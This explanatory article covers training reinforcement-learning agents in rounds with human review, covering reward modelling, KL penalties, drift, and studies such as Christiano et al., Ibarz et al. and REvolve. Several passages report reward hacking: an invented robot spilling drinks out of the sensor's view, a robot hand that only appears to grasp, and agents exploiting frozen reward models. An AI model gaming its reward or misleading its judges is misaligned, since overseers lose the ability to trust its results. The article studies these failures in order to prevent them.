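# Training in Rounds: Pausing an Agent's Learning for Human Review and Revising Its Reward

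## How a training loop with human review works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions that earned high scores become more likely. Researchers call the system's rule for choosing actions its policy, and the rule that assigns the scores its reward function. A policy may move the joints of a simulated robot, press the buttons of a video game or choose the next word of a chatbot's reply. Training pushes the average reward up whether or not the reward matches what people wanted.

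Writing a reward function that does match is hard, and designers rarely manage it on the first attempt. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) describe how designers repeatedly evaluate and adjust a reward function until they find it acceptable. In one example they give, an agent drove a boat in a race, and the policy with the highest reward hit special targets along the track instead of moving forward to the goal. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem despite the excellent score.

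Training in rounds makes human review part of the method. Engineers train a policy for a while, show people what it now does, use their judgements to change the reward, and train again. For language models, repeating reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in this way is usually called iterated RLHF. Each full cycle is called a round, or a generation in some projects.

### One round, step by step

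A round starts with a policy and a reward function. The training algorithm runs the policy many times, scores the results and updates the policy, and nobody looks at individual results during this stage. The engineers then stop training and freeze the policy, so that all the results people review come from the same version. For example, in *LLM-Auction* (2025), a method for placing advertisements in chatbot replies, the developers freeze the policy, deploy it, collect user feedback and refit the reward before updating the policy against the new reward.

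The engineers sample rollouts from the frozen policy. A rollout is a recorded stretch of behaviour, such as a video clip of a robot or a reply to a user's question. People then judge the rollouts. They can rate each one on a scale, but many projects ask for a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two rollouts is better. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives several reasons for using comparisons: a relative order takes less mental effort than an exact score, the worse rollout serves as a baseline for the better one, and a ranking of N replies yields N(N−1)/2 comparisons, so four replies give six. But the survey also cites work on translation in which comparisons produced no better agreement between judges than ratings did.

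The next step is to revise the reward. An engineer edits it if it is written as code. If it is learned, the judgements become training data for a reward model, usually a neural network, which takes in a rollout and outputs a number.

Before training on the revised reward, the engineers should check it, usually by setting some comparisons aside and seeing whether the new reward predicts them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, held back a fraction 1/e of their comparisons, about 37 per cent, from each reward model for this purpose. Passing this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-out comparisons show the same policies as the rest of the data. The engineers then resume training from the policy they froze, or restart from an earlier one, and the next round begins.

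### Turning comparisons into rewards

A comparison only says which rollout a person liked better, while training needs a number for each rollout. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. If rollouts A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability that A is chosen is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Engineers fit a reward model by adjusting it until its probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the choice a person made.

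The formula assumes that all judges share one reward function. If they disagree, the fitted model returns an average that may suit none of them, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out. The formula also implies that the chance of an error approaches zero when one rollout is far better than the other. But anyone can press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a judge answers at random.

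### An invented example: the delivery robot

In this invented example, a company trains a robot to deliver drinks, and the first reward is the robot's speed, s. Policy A drives at s = 10 and spills 4 drinks per shift, while Policy B drives at s = 8 and spills none. The reward ranks A above B, but reviewers who watch recordings of both prefer B 9 times in 10.

With speed as the reward, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will choose B with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12 per cent, but they chose it 90 per cent of the time. For the formula to give 90 per cent, B must score ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than A. The engineers therefore add a penalty c for each spill, making the reward s − c × spills. Policy B still scores 8 and policy A now scores 10 − 4c, so the difference is 4c − 2. Setting that equal to 2.2 gives c ≈ 1.05, which lowers A's score to about 5.8.

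This calculation depends on the engineers' choice to keep one point of reward per unit of speed. If they had used two, the same 9-in-10 preference rate would have given c ≈ 1.55, and a spill would have cancelled out the reward for 0.77 units of speed instead of 1.05. One preference rate can determine only one number, so the reviewers would have to compare more policies to settle the trade-off between speed and spills. Chaudhari and colleagues make the general point that many reward functions fit a given set of judgements perfectly, but almost all of them fail to represent what people want in other situations.

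Training resumes with the new reward and produces policy C. C drives at 10 and spills drinks behind its rear wheels when it corners, outside the spill sensor's view. The sensor counts no spills, so C scores 10 and beats B. The held-out comparisons don't reveal the problem, because the sensor detected every spill in the recordings of A and B. The company discovers it at the next review, when people watch the new recordings and see a wet floor.

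Raising c does not help at that point, because 10 − c × 0 is 10 for any c. The engineers have to change what the reward measures, perhaps by weighing each cup on arrival. The review worked only because people watched video; reviewers who relied on the sensor's log would have approved policy C.

### The KL penalty

Between reviews, engineers have a way of limiting how far a policy can move. They pick a reference policy, often the one with which training began, and charge the new policy for departing from it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the full reward for a reply y to a prompt x in the standard form:

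total reward = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives this reply, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference policy, and β sets the size of the penalty. It is called the KL penalty because the logarithm, averaged over the current policy's replies, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

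In the invented example, suppose the reference policy drives like B half the time and like C once in a thousand deliveries. A policy that always drives like C incurs a penalty of β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, while one that always drives like B incurs β ln 2, or about 0.7β. C's lead of 2 points disappears once β exceeds about 0.32. But a safe and faster way of cornering would incur the same 6.9β penalty if it was equally rare at the start, because the penalty depends on how unusual a behaviour is, regardless of whether people would like it. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which a larger β limits the damage from a wrong reward but also holds back the improvement that a right one would bring.

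This penalty is widely used, but it is unclear how much it protects. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models against learned rewards and measured true quality with a separate, much larger reward model that stood in for people. At a given distance from the starting policy, true quality was the same whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training earlier. They add that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

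### Why one round of feedback may fail

Policy C is an extreme case of a problem that occurs to some degree in every run. The first round of judgements covers only what the first policy did. Training then changes the policy, so the reward has to score behaviour that nobody judged. This difference between the behaviour a reward model was trained on and the behaviour it now scores is called distribution shift. If the measured reward keeps rising while the quality people wanted levels off or falls, researchers call this overoptimisation. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that a reward model is least reliable at high scores because the first policy's outputs were mostly mediocre, so the model was trained on few good ones.

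Christiano and colleagues gave an early demonstration with the video game Pong, collecting all their comparisons at the start of training and none afterwards. Some of the resulting agents avoided losing points but never scored, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A program made the comparisons from the game's real score, so careless judging was not the cause.

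Collecting more judgements in the first round may not solve the problem, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If no reward model of the chosen type can reproduce human preferences exactly, the model that best fits people's judgements of the first policy's replies will generally differ from the one that best fits their judgements of a later policy's replies. Even with unlimited data from the first policy, the later policy would therefore train against a reward model that is generally not the best one for its own replies.

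The argument depends on the condition about the type of model. A reward model that can represent human preferences exactly could in principle learn them from unlimited data, if the first policy occasionally produced every kind of reply. The robot's reward could not represent them exactly. No value of c in s − c × spills puts both A and C below B, because the formula has no term for spills that the sensor misses.

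The direct remedy is to collect on-policy data, meaning rollouts from the current policy or judgements of them, as a new round does. Ackermann and colleagues consider this expensive and slow, and propose reusing the old judgements with new weights. A comparison gets more weight if the current policy is more likely than the first one to produce its two replies. If one reply has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison counts six times. In their tests on summaries and chatbot replies, this led to better final policies than standard RLHF without new judgements. However, as the policy moves away from the first one, a few comparisons get most of the weight and the estimate becomes noisy. The method is also limited to what people have already seen, so reweighting recordings of A and B would not have revealed policy C.

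New judgements are also limited, because people can only judge what they are shown. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, because the judges approved what looked like a grasp. In another round with the same view of the hand, they would have approved it again.

### Choices in the design of a loop

The halt for review is optional. Christiano and colleagues let the policy keep acting and learning while people compared clips and the reward model learned from each new comparison as it arrived. This meant the reward changed while the policy was training on it, so they chose learning algorithms that tolerate such changes. Halting adds waiting time, but it yields a set of judgements about one known policy and gives the team a point at which it can decide to stop. Recorded rollouts also help with a difficulty that Arzate Cruz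 and Igarashi describe for live feedback: a person always reacts a little after the event, and the training algorithm has to infer whether the reaction refers to the last action or to a whole sequence of them.

A reward can be written as code or learned by a model from examples. Engineers can inspect a reward written as code, so one who reads "s − c × spills" can ask what happens if the sensor misses a spill. Human judgement can be added as a term. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's notation, the new reward is R′ = R + F, where R comes from the environment and F from a person. But the programmer has to foresee every obstacle the system may meet, and some goals can't be coded at all, such as making a reply funny. A reward model can learn such goals, but it can also learn things nobody meant to teach. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on examples in which the longer answers were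 better. It may learn to score longer answers higher in every case, and the policy will then give very long answers to questions that need short ones. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen in other experiments.

After the second round the team has two sets of judgements, and the older set is about a policy that no longer exists. Wolf and colleagues distinguish three ways of handling this: train the reward model on the newest set alone, on all sets together, or on a sample of fixed size drawn from all of them. Training on all sets takes more compute each round, but discarding old judgements can lose information the reward model still needs. If the robot's engineers threw out the comparisons of A and B, the next reward might account for hidden spills but penalize ordinary ones too little. For their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 judgements so that new ones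 would have enough influence. Keeping everything did best in the simulated rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran, but those rounds used a program with fixed standards as the judge and so didn't test what happens when human standards change.

The team must also decide which policy to train next. Continuing from the last one saves computation and keeps its gains, but also its faults. A robot that starts the round with policy C, for example, has to unlearn that policy's way of cornering. Long training can also make a policy's behaviour so uniform that it has little left to try. Restarting from the original policy avoids both problems but limits how far the policy can get, since each round begins from the same place. Wolf and colleagues combine the two approaches by averaging the network weights from the start and the end of the previous round. The decision also affects the KL penalty. If each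 round's starting point becomes the new reference, the penalty resets to zero every round, and the policy can move far from the original over many rounds while incurring only a small penalty in each.

### Three kinds of drift

Running more than one round adds the problem of drift, which is a change between reviews in the policy's behaviour, the judges' standards or the target itself.

Training is meant to change the policy's behaviour. The change does harm when the policy starts to behave in ways that the judgements behind the reward didn't cover. Fresh on-policy data and a KL penalty, both already described, help guard against this.

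The judges' standards also change, partly in response to the policy. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people grading language model outputs changed their criteria to fit the outputs they saw, which it calls criteria drift. By its account, more time would probably not have settled the criteria, because they depended on the outputs, and new outputs may require people to grade again. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) leaves open how much of this change is a real shift in criteria and how much is a reaction to the particular examples shown. Either way, the same judgement may mean something different in round three than it did in round one.

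The effect can be large. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines votes on pairs of frozen language models, which cannot get worse. The share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of 18 such models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Subtracting the monthly change seen in other frozen pairs reduced that average to 0.19 points. The robot's reviewers could get a similar baseline by judging the old recordings of A and B again in every round. If the preference for B rose from 90 to 97 per cent, the robot could not be the reason, because the recordings would be the same.

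Tired reviewers can seem to have changed their standards when they are only applying them less reliably. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows annotators through sessions of 200 images and identifies 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second, though some seem to have been clicking at random. Less reliable answers still shift the reward. If a fifth of the robot reviewers' answers were random, the share preferring B would fall from 90 to 82 per cent and the fitted penalty per spill from 1.05 to 0.88, even if the reviewers cared about spills as much as before.

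The target drifts when people start to want something else. If the drinks company switched to sealed bottles, for example, a penalty for spills would only slow the robot down. There is little research on this. In the closest study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), researchers tuned a system for generating ideas to a snapshot of people's criteria, then collected new ratings later. They used control ideas, rated both times, to correct for the change in ratings. Such controls can reveal that ratings have changed, but not why. The team should subtract the change if the reviewers have become stricter about the same goal, but if they now want something different, subtracting it would train the policy towards their old goal.

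## Learning a reward from comparisons in games and simulated robots

Researchers had trained agents with human judgements well before 2017, but mostly on small problems. Some systems learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which is impractical for a video game that takes thousands of hours of play to master. Others relied on engineers to choose the few relevant features in advance. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots while people judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did.

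### Three processes side by side

The system ran three processes at once. In the first, the policy acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it towards behaviour that the current reward model scored highly. The second cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from recordings of the policy's behaviour and sent them to a person. The person picked the better clip, called a tie or answered "can't tell", and the system discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". The third fitted the reward model to the comparisons and passed the updated model back to the first. No process waited for another, so the same move in a game could earn a different reward an hour later.

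The system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used their average as the reward. It also used the models to choose which pairs of clips to show people. For every pair it showed, it drew about ten candidates, had each model predict the winner, and kept the pairs with the most varied predictions. For example, it would prefer a pair in which the models gave the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning to one in which all three gave it 80 per cent. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation of the ideal, which was to ask the questions whose answers would be most useful to the agent.

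For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random, and the rest were scheduled at a decreasing rate. The rate fell to half its starting value after 2 million frames of training and to a quarter after 6 million. The early comparisons gave the policy a usable initial reward, and the later ones kept the reward model up to date as the policy changed.

Most of the judges were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. A robot task took 700 comparisons and an Atari game took 5,500. Each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

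The researchers hid each task's true reward from the agent and used it only for scoring. With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. Results in the games were weaker. Agents trained on human judgements made progress in most of them, but in Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because such short clips of that game are hard to understand. Each result with human judges comes from a single run.

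The method is most useful when nobody has a reward function. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. They judged these comparisons themselves, and the evidence of success is a video because there was no true reward to measure against.

### The ablation without fresh comparisons

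Christiano and colleagues then ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time to see which parts it needed. One version, which produced the endless Pong rallies mentioned earlier, used only comparisons from the start of training. It kept the same learning algorithm, reward model design, judging program and budget of 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. (An appendix mentions 5,000 for pretraining on the games, so the early-only agents there may have had slightly fewer.) The agents did poorly, and almost the only difference was when the comparisons were collected.

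In Pong, each player moves a paddle and scores by getting the ball past the other player. A policy that moves at random misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won points. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but it had little chance to learn that scoring is good. Random play also rarely produces long rallies, so the judge would have had few chances to compare a winning shot with another safe return. This would explain why some agents returned every ball but never scored.

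This account of the early clips is a reconstruction, because Christiano and colleagues give only the general cause, distribution shift. They concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. The experiment does not show how often, because it compared only a steady flow of comparisons with none after the start.

### Freezing a finished reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, came closer to training in rounds. Each run was divided into 500 iterations of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed within each iteration. In the runs with human judges, contractors compared new clips about every six hours, or every 12 iterations, which works out at some 40 batches over about ten days. The full budget was 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of a person's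 time. The researchers also gave each agent recordings of an expert player to imitate at the start, because in games such as Montezuma's Revenge an agent that explores at random makes no progress from comparisons alone.

Ibarz and colleagues used a program as the judge in most of their experiments. When people judged instead, scores were similar in most games and clearly worse in three. The researchers attributed the lower scores to labelling mistakes and to what the contractors chose to reward. They did not blame the six-hour wait, but they did not test its effect separately.

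In their most informative test, they took the reward model from the best run of each game after training had finished, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a mature reward model from its first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the new agent overoptimised the frozen reward model, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

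Each of these reward models had worked well for the policy that trained alongside it. When that policy began to exploit a mistake in the reward model, some of the clips sent for judgement showed the exploit, the judge marked them down, and the next update could correct the mistake. A new agent presumably takes a different path through the game and finds mistakes that the first one never exploited, and these went uncorrected because the reward model was frozen. Some of the mistakes were in timing: the models scored long stretches of play fairly accurately but were less precise about exactly when a reward was due, and in some games an agent could exploit this.

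Engineers therefore cannot safely reuse a reward model to train a new policy just because it has already produced a good one. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when the feedback was frozen, and concluded that keeping a person in the loop effectively prevents this, at least in Atari games. With live feedback, they saw only temporary drops in the true score, especially when the judgements contained errors.

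Fresh judgements did not correct errors that the contractors kept making. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's own score does not, and the agent became passive.

### Relabelling stored experience

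Changing the reward during training causes trouble for algorithms that learn from old experience. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which update the policy from what it has just done and then discard that experience. Off-policy algorithms store each step in a replay buffer, usually as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. They learn from these records many times, so the agent needs much less practice. But the recorded rewards come from the reward model as it was at the time, so they are out of date once the model changes.

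In the example of the invented delivery robot, the penalty for spills cut the reward for a shift driven like policy A from 10 to 5.8 and left policy B's at 8. Suppose the buffer holds nine of A's shifts from before the review, and the robot then drives a tenth in the same way. The old records still have a reward of 10 and the new one has 5.8, so the average is 9.58, and an algorithm that relies on these records will keep ranking A's driving above B's. The robot would have to spill drinks on nine shifts after the review before the average fell to 7.9, just below B's reward. If the engineers recalculate the reward in every record, the reward for all of A's shifts drops to 5.8 without any new driving.

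In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) relabelled every record in the buffer with a newly calculated reward each time they refitted the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something equivalent by storing records without rewards and computing the reward with the current model whenever the algorithm drew a record. To measure what relabelling contributes, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons made by a program, in sessions of 70 every 20,000 steps, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. They repeated each version ten times and found that relabelling improved performance significantly.

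The shift example leaves out that real off-policy algorithms estimate the sum of future rewards, so a wrong reward in one record also distorts the estimates for the situations leading up to it. After relabelling, the algorithm still has to retrain those estimates. The records must also contain whatever the new reward measures. If the drinks company starts weighing cups on arrival to catch policy C's hidden spills, it can't recalculate the reward for old shifts on which nobody weighed a cup. Relabelling also adds no new human judgement, so if the latest reward model is wrong about some old behaviour, every record of that behaviour in the buffer will get a wrong reward.

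An untrained policy moves at random, so a person can hardly tell which of two early clips is closer to walking. Lee and colleagues therefore also let the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone judged it, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it had already visited. This further improved the results on the four-legged robot.

With 1,400 comparisons, their agents matched agents trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its own benchmark, although it received at least as many comparisons. The authors taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons they judged themselves, while the 2017 work used 900. Neither backflip has a score, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. The authors also tried a two-legged robot whose benchmark supplies a reward written as code. An agent trained on that reward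 got the maximum score while walking on one leg, but an agent trained on 200 human comparisons used both legs.

### Feedback before the agent acts

In all these loops, people see a behaviour only after the agent has done it. That is acceptable in a game, but a real robot could drive off a ledge before anyone reviews its behaviour. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing people imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, learns a simulator from recorded experience and uses it to generate clips of things the agent might do. Some clips maximise the current reward model's score, so that people can spot mistakes an agent would exploit. Others minimise that score, maximise disagreement among several reward models, or differ as much as possible from anything people have judged before.

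Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with a trap that the agent rarely came near during training. After deployment, the ReQueST agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on clips of real behaviour failed 75 per cent of the time. However, a program did the judging, and the simulator learned from random exploration, which could be dangerous in the real world.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, replaced both with people. Their agent had to eat apples in a three-dimensional arena with open edges, a computer environment that stood in for the real world. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall off, and the researchers trained the simulator on their recordings. In the first round of feedback, a contractor watched 500 simulated clips of random movement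 and drew a curve for each, called a reward sketch, showing how good every moment was. The researchers fitted a reward model to these sketches and used it to compose 200 more clips, half with a high predicted reward and half with a low one, which a contractor sketched in the second round. The two rounds took 10 hours, and the agent acted in the arena only after they were finished.

The ReQueST agent ate 2 of the 3 apples on average. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all 3, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of its falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

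The second round added a search for the reward model's mistakes before an agent could exploit them, which the frozen Atari models lacked. But the search can find only mistakes that the simulator can depict, and it relies on people recognising danger when they see it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that people may not manage this with more capable systems. The sketches also rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever, and the researchers had to add a coded bonus for the moment when an apple disappeared. The method takes a lot of human time, with 16 hours of exploration for every hour of judging.

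### Choosing what to ask

The evidence that choosing clips carefully saves human time is mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that picking clips by disagreement did worse than random choice in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues dropped this method because it brought no improvement and slowed updates to the reward model. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it helped with the four-legged robot and generally with the harder manipulation tasks, but made little difference in the easier ones. Perhaps almost any pair of clips is informative enough in an easy task.

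*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a system that asks trainers to judge single actions. After each episode, the system calculates how uncertain it is that each action the agent took was the best available, and asks whether the action was right or wrong only in the most uncertain cases. It also estimates how reliable each trainer is and weights their answers accordingly. In preliminary tests on small games and a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes, agents learned faster in most tasks. However, the trainers were simulated, and their answers directly changed how the policy chose actions, without changing the reward. The study did not test whether the same selection rule would help a reward model.

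The form of the question also affects how many labels are needed. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) guided an agent's exploration with feedback on how an action should change, such as "more to the left". In a billiards game, this took a fifth as many labels as good-or-bad scores for the same gain in speed, and in steering a four-legged robot to a goal it took almost ten times fewer. Demonstrations needed even fewer labels in the steering task, 50 to 100 compared with 350 to 500 for the directional feedback. A program supplied the labels in all these comparisons, and people did so only in a final test on a real robot. Directional feedback also requires a trainer who knows which way to correct each action. Someone may not know how each joint should move in a backflip but can still say which of two attempts was better.

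## Reward code rewritten between generations in REvolve

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward as readable Python code and has a language model, GPT-4, rewrite it. Engineers can look through this code for the line that makes a policy misbehave, which they can't do with a learned reward model. People compare video clips of the trained policies and tick boxes about what they liked, without editing the code themselves. Their answers determine which reward functions are kept and what GPT-4 writes next.

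REvolve is an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of candidates, makes variants of the better ones and drops the worse ones, so it needs a fitness function to score each candidate. Hazra and colleagues point out that anyone who could write a reliable fitness function for good driving could probably have written a good reward function too, so they had people supply the fitness score by watching the agent. They tested this on a simulated car in city streets, a simulated humanoid learning to run, and Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door.

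### One generation, step by step

GPT-4 first receives a description of the task and a list of the variables it may use, such as the car's speed, its distance from the intended path and its last four steering actions. The driving task is to go 1,000 time steps without a crash, drive smoothly and keep a speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second. The researchers renamed the variables and left out the simulator's name so that GPT-4 would be less likely to copy a published reward function from memory. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions, each a sum of components that it chooses.

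The engineers train a separate policy on each of the 16 reward functions until training converges, so each policy's behavior results from one fixed reward function. In the Atari and robot experiments, a single policy kept learning while its reward changed.

People then watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips from different policies and choose the better one or call a tie. They also tick boxes to mark which aspects of the behaviour were satisfactory and which needed work. A program turns the choices into a score for each policy and joins the ticked boxes into sentences.

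REvolve divides its reward functions into 13 groups, or sub-populations. A new function joins its group if it scores at least the group's average. Hazra and colleagues chose the average as the threshold, rather than the best score, to preserve variety. Occasionally, a reward function moves to another group.

To produce the next generation, the program picks one of two operations with equal probability. In a mutation, GPT-4 changes a single component of one parent function. In a crossover, it combines the most successful components of two parents. Functions with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The prompt contains the parents' code, their scores, the human comments and a log of how each component's value changed during training. If a component hardly changed, the training algorithm probably couldn't improve it as written, and the prompt includes a suggestion to rescale, rewrite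 or remove it. In a test on the driving task, using both operations worked better than crossover alone, and mutation alone worked worst.

After seven generations the search returns the policy with the highest score. It can stop earlier if a policy reaches the level of a human driver.

### From comparisons to Elo scores

The score is an Elo rating, a system devised for ranking chess players. Every policy starts at 1500. Before a comparison between policies A and B, the formula gives A an expected score:

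expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A's rating then changes by K × (actual score − expected score), with K = 32. If A and B both stand at 1500, the expected score is 0.5. A win adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, which puts A at 1516 and B at 1484. If the two are compared again, A's expected score is about 0.55, so a second win adds only about 14.5 points and a loss subtracts about 17.5.

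Elo scoring is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points for each unit of reward. A reward model scores what the policy does at every step of training, so the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. REvolve uses Elo scores only to select among finished reward functions, not to train policies. With 16 candidates in a generation, there is much less opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes, though a reward function whose policy merely looks good for 40 seconds will still tend to be selected.

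Elo ratings are also noisy when K is this large. A policy that is no better than its opponents has about a 17 per cent chance of winning at least seven of ten comparisons, and winning seven would raise its rating by roughly 50 points. Each generation has 200 pairwise comparisons, so a new policy appears in 25 on average, or fewer if older policies take part.

Hazra and colleagues matched new policies against older ones as well as each other, and updated all the ratings at the end of each generation. One policy gains the rating points that another loses, so if each generation competed only with itself, its average would stay at 1500 and nobody could see any progress. The researchers prefer these ratings to absolute marks because judges who mark clips out of ten have to adjust their scale as the policies improve.

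Pairwise choices remove the problem of scale, but the judges' standards can still drift. Early judges might mostly look for crashes, while later judges, who see few crashes, mostly look for jerky steering. Ratings that reuse the early comparisons would then mix the two standards.

### One change to the code

An appendix to the paper shows a mutation for the driving task. The judges were satisfied with collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed, and the handling of turns and intersections. They ticked smooth steering as a weakness. GPT-4 picked out the component called the smooth driving bonus, which depends on s, the standard deviation of the last four steering actions, and on a constant T:

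old bonus = exp(−T × s / 0.1)

new bonus = exp(−T × s² / 0.1²).

GPT-4 explained that squaring would tolerate small corrections and penalise erratic steering more severely. Squaring does have this effect. With T = 1, both formulas give a bonus of 0.37 at s = 0.1. Squaring raises the bonus from 0.61 to 0.78 for gentler steering at s = 0.05, and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02 for rougher steering at s = 0.2.

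GPT-4 also predicted that the new formula would give the learning algorithm a sharper signal, which is only partly right. A car that improves from s = 0.3 to s = 0.2 gains 0.09 under the old formula but only 0.02 under the new one, because both values of the new bonus are close to zero. A policy that steers very badly therefore gains less reward for improving than before. Nobody can tell from the code which effect will matter more, so REvolve tests this by training a policy on it.

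Reading the code does help catch another kind of discrepancy, which the judges could not have noticed because they see only clips. The best driving reward that REvolve found lists a penalty of 100 for a collision and 10 for nearly standing still. The last line of the code then limits the total to between −1 and 1, so either one results in a reward of exactly −1 at the step where it occurs. An engineer who read only the list of penalties would wrongly conclude that a collision is penalized ten times as heavily at that step. A collision is still worse overall, because it ends the drive and the car loses all later rewards.

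### How people ranked the final policies

For the final test, Hazra and colleagues recruited evaluators who had not taken part in the search. The evaluators compared clips of the best policy from each method, including REvolve and Eureka, an earlier method that builds only on the best reward function of each generation. Eureka received the same kind of human scores and comments as REvolve. Both methods also had an "Auto" version, in which a hand-written fitness function replaced the human scores and training statistics replaced the comments. The comparison also included a policy trained on a reward written by experts and, in the driving task, clips of a human driver.

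The table gives REvolve's lead in Elo points and the resulting expected score, which is the share of comparisons REvolve should win, counting a tie as half a win.

| REvolve against | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | −11 (48%) | – | – |
| Eureka with human feedback | +76 (61%) | +29 (54%) | +72 (60%) |
| REvolve Auto | +46 (57%) | +72 (60%) | +70 (60%) |
| Eureka Auto | +164 (72%) | +152 (71%) | +151 (70%) |
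| Expert-written reward | +178 (74%) | +179 (74%) | +179 (74%) |

REvolve came first in both tasks that had no human driver, and second to the human in the third. Its lead over the expert-written rewards is large. Its lead over Eureka on the humanoid task is 29 rating points, which corresponds to a 54 per cent win rate, and a team would need about 600 direct comparisons to distinguish that from 50 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The paper gives no margins of error for its ratings.

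Some of the true gaps may be larger. All ratings start at 1500 and move by less than 32 points per comparison, so they may not have finished spreading out after only a few. The order of the methods is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### The hand-written score

The paper also reports results scored by the hand-written fitness functions instead of by people. The driving function averages scores for keeping a suitable speed and staying close to the planned path, with penalties for collisions. The humanoid's score is its average forward speed if it stays upright for 1,000 steps, and zero if it falls. The hand scores 1 for opening the door within 50 steps, 0.5 if it takes all 400, and zero if it fails.

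On this measure too, REvolve with human feedback beat its Auto version. Its best driving reward scored 0.84 against 0.81, the best humanoid reached an average speed of 5.67 against 4.71, and the best hand scored 0.81 against 0.64. This is surprising, because the Auto version selected its reward functions by this score and the human judges did not. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the automatic feedback on the humanoid and the hand was too sparse to guide GPT-4, while people's comments were more detailed. That is plausible, but the Auto version replaced both the human ranking and the human comments, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the difference.

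The finding that progress levels off by generation 5 also comes from the hand-written score. Elo ratings could not have shown this because they are relative, and a policy's rating falls when better policies enter the comparison. People might have seen improvements in generations 6 and 7 that the score doesn't measure, such as a more natural gait.

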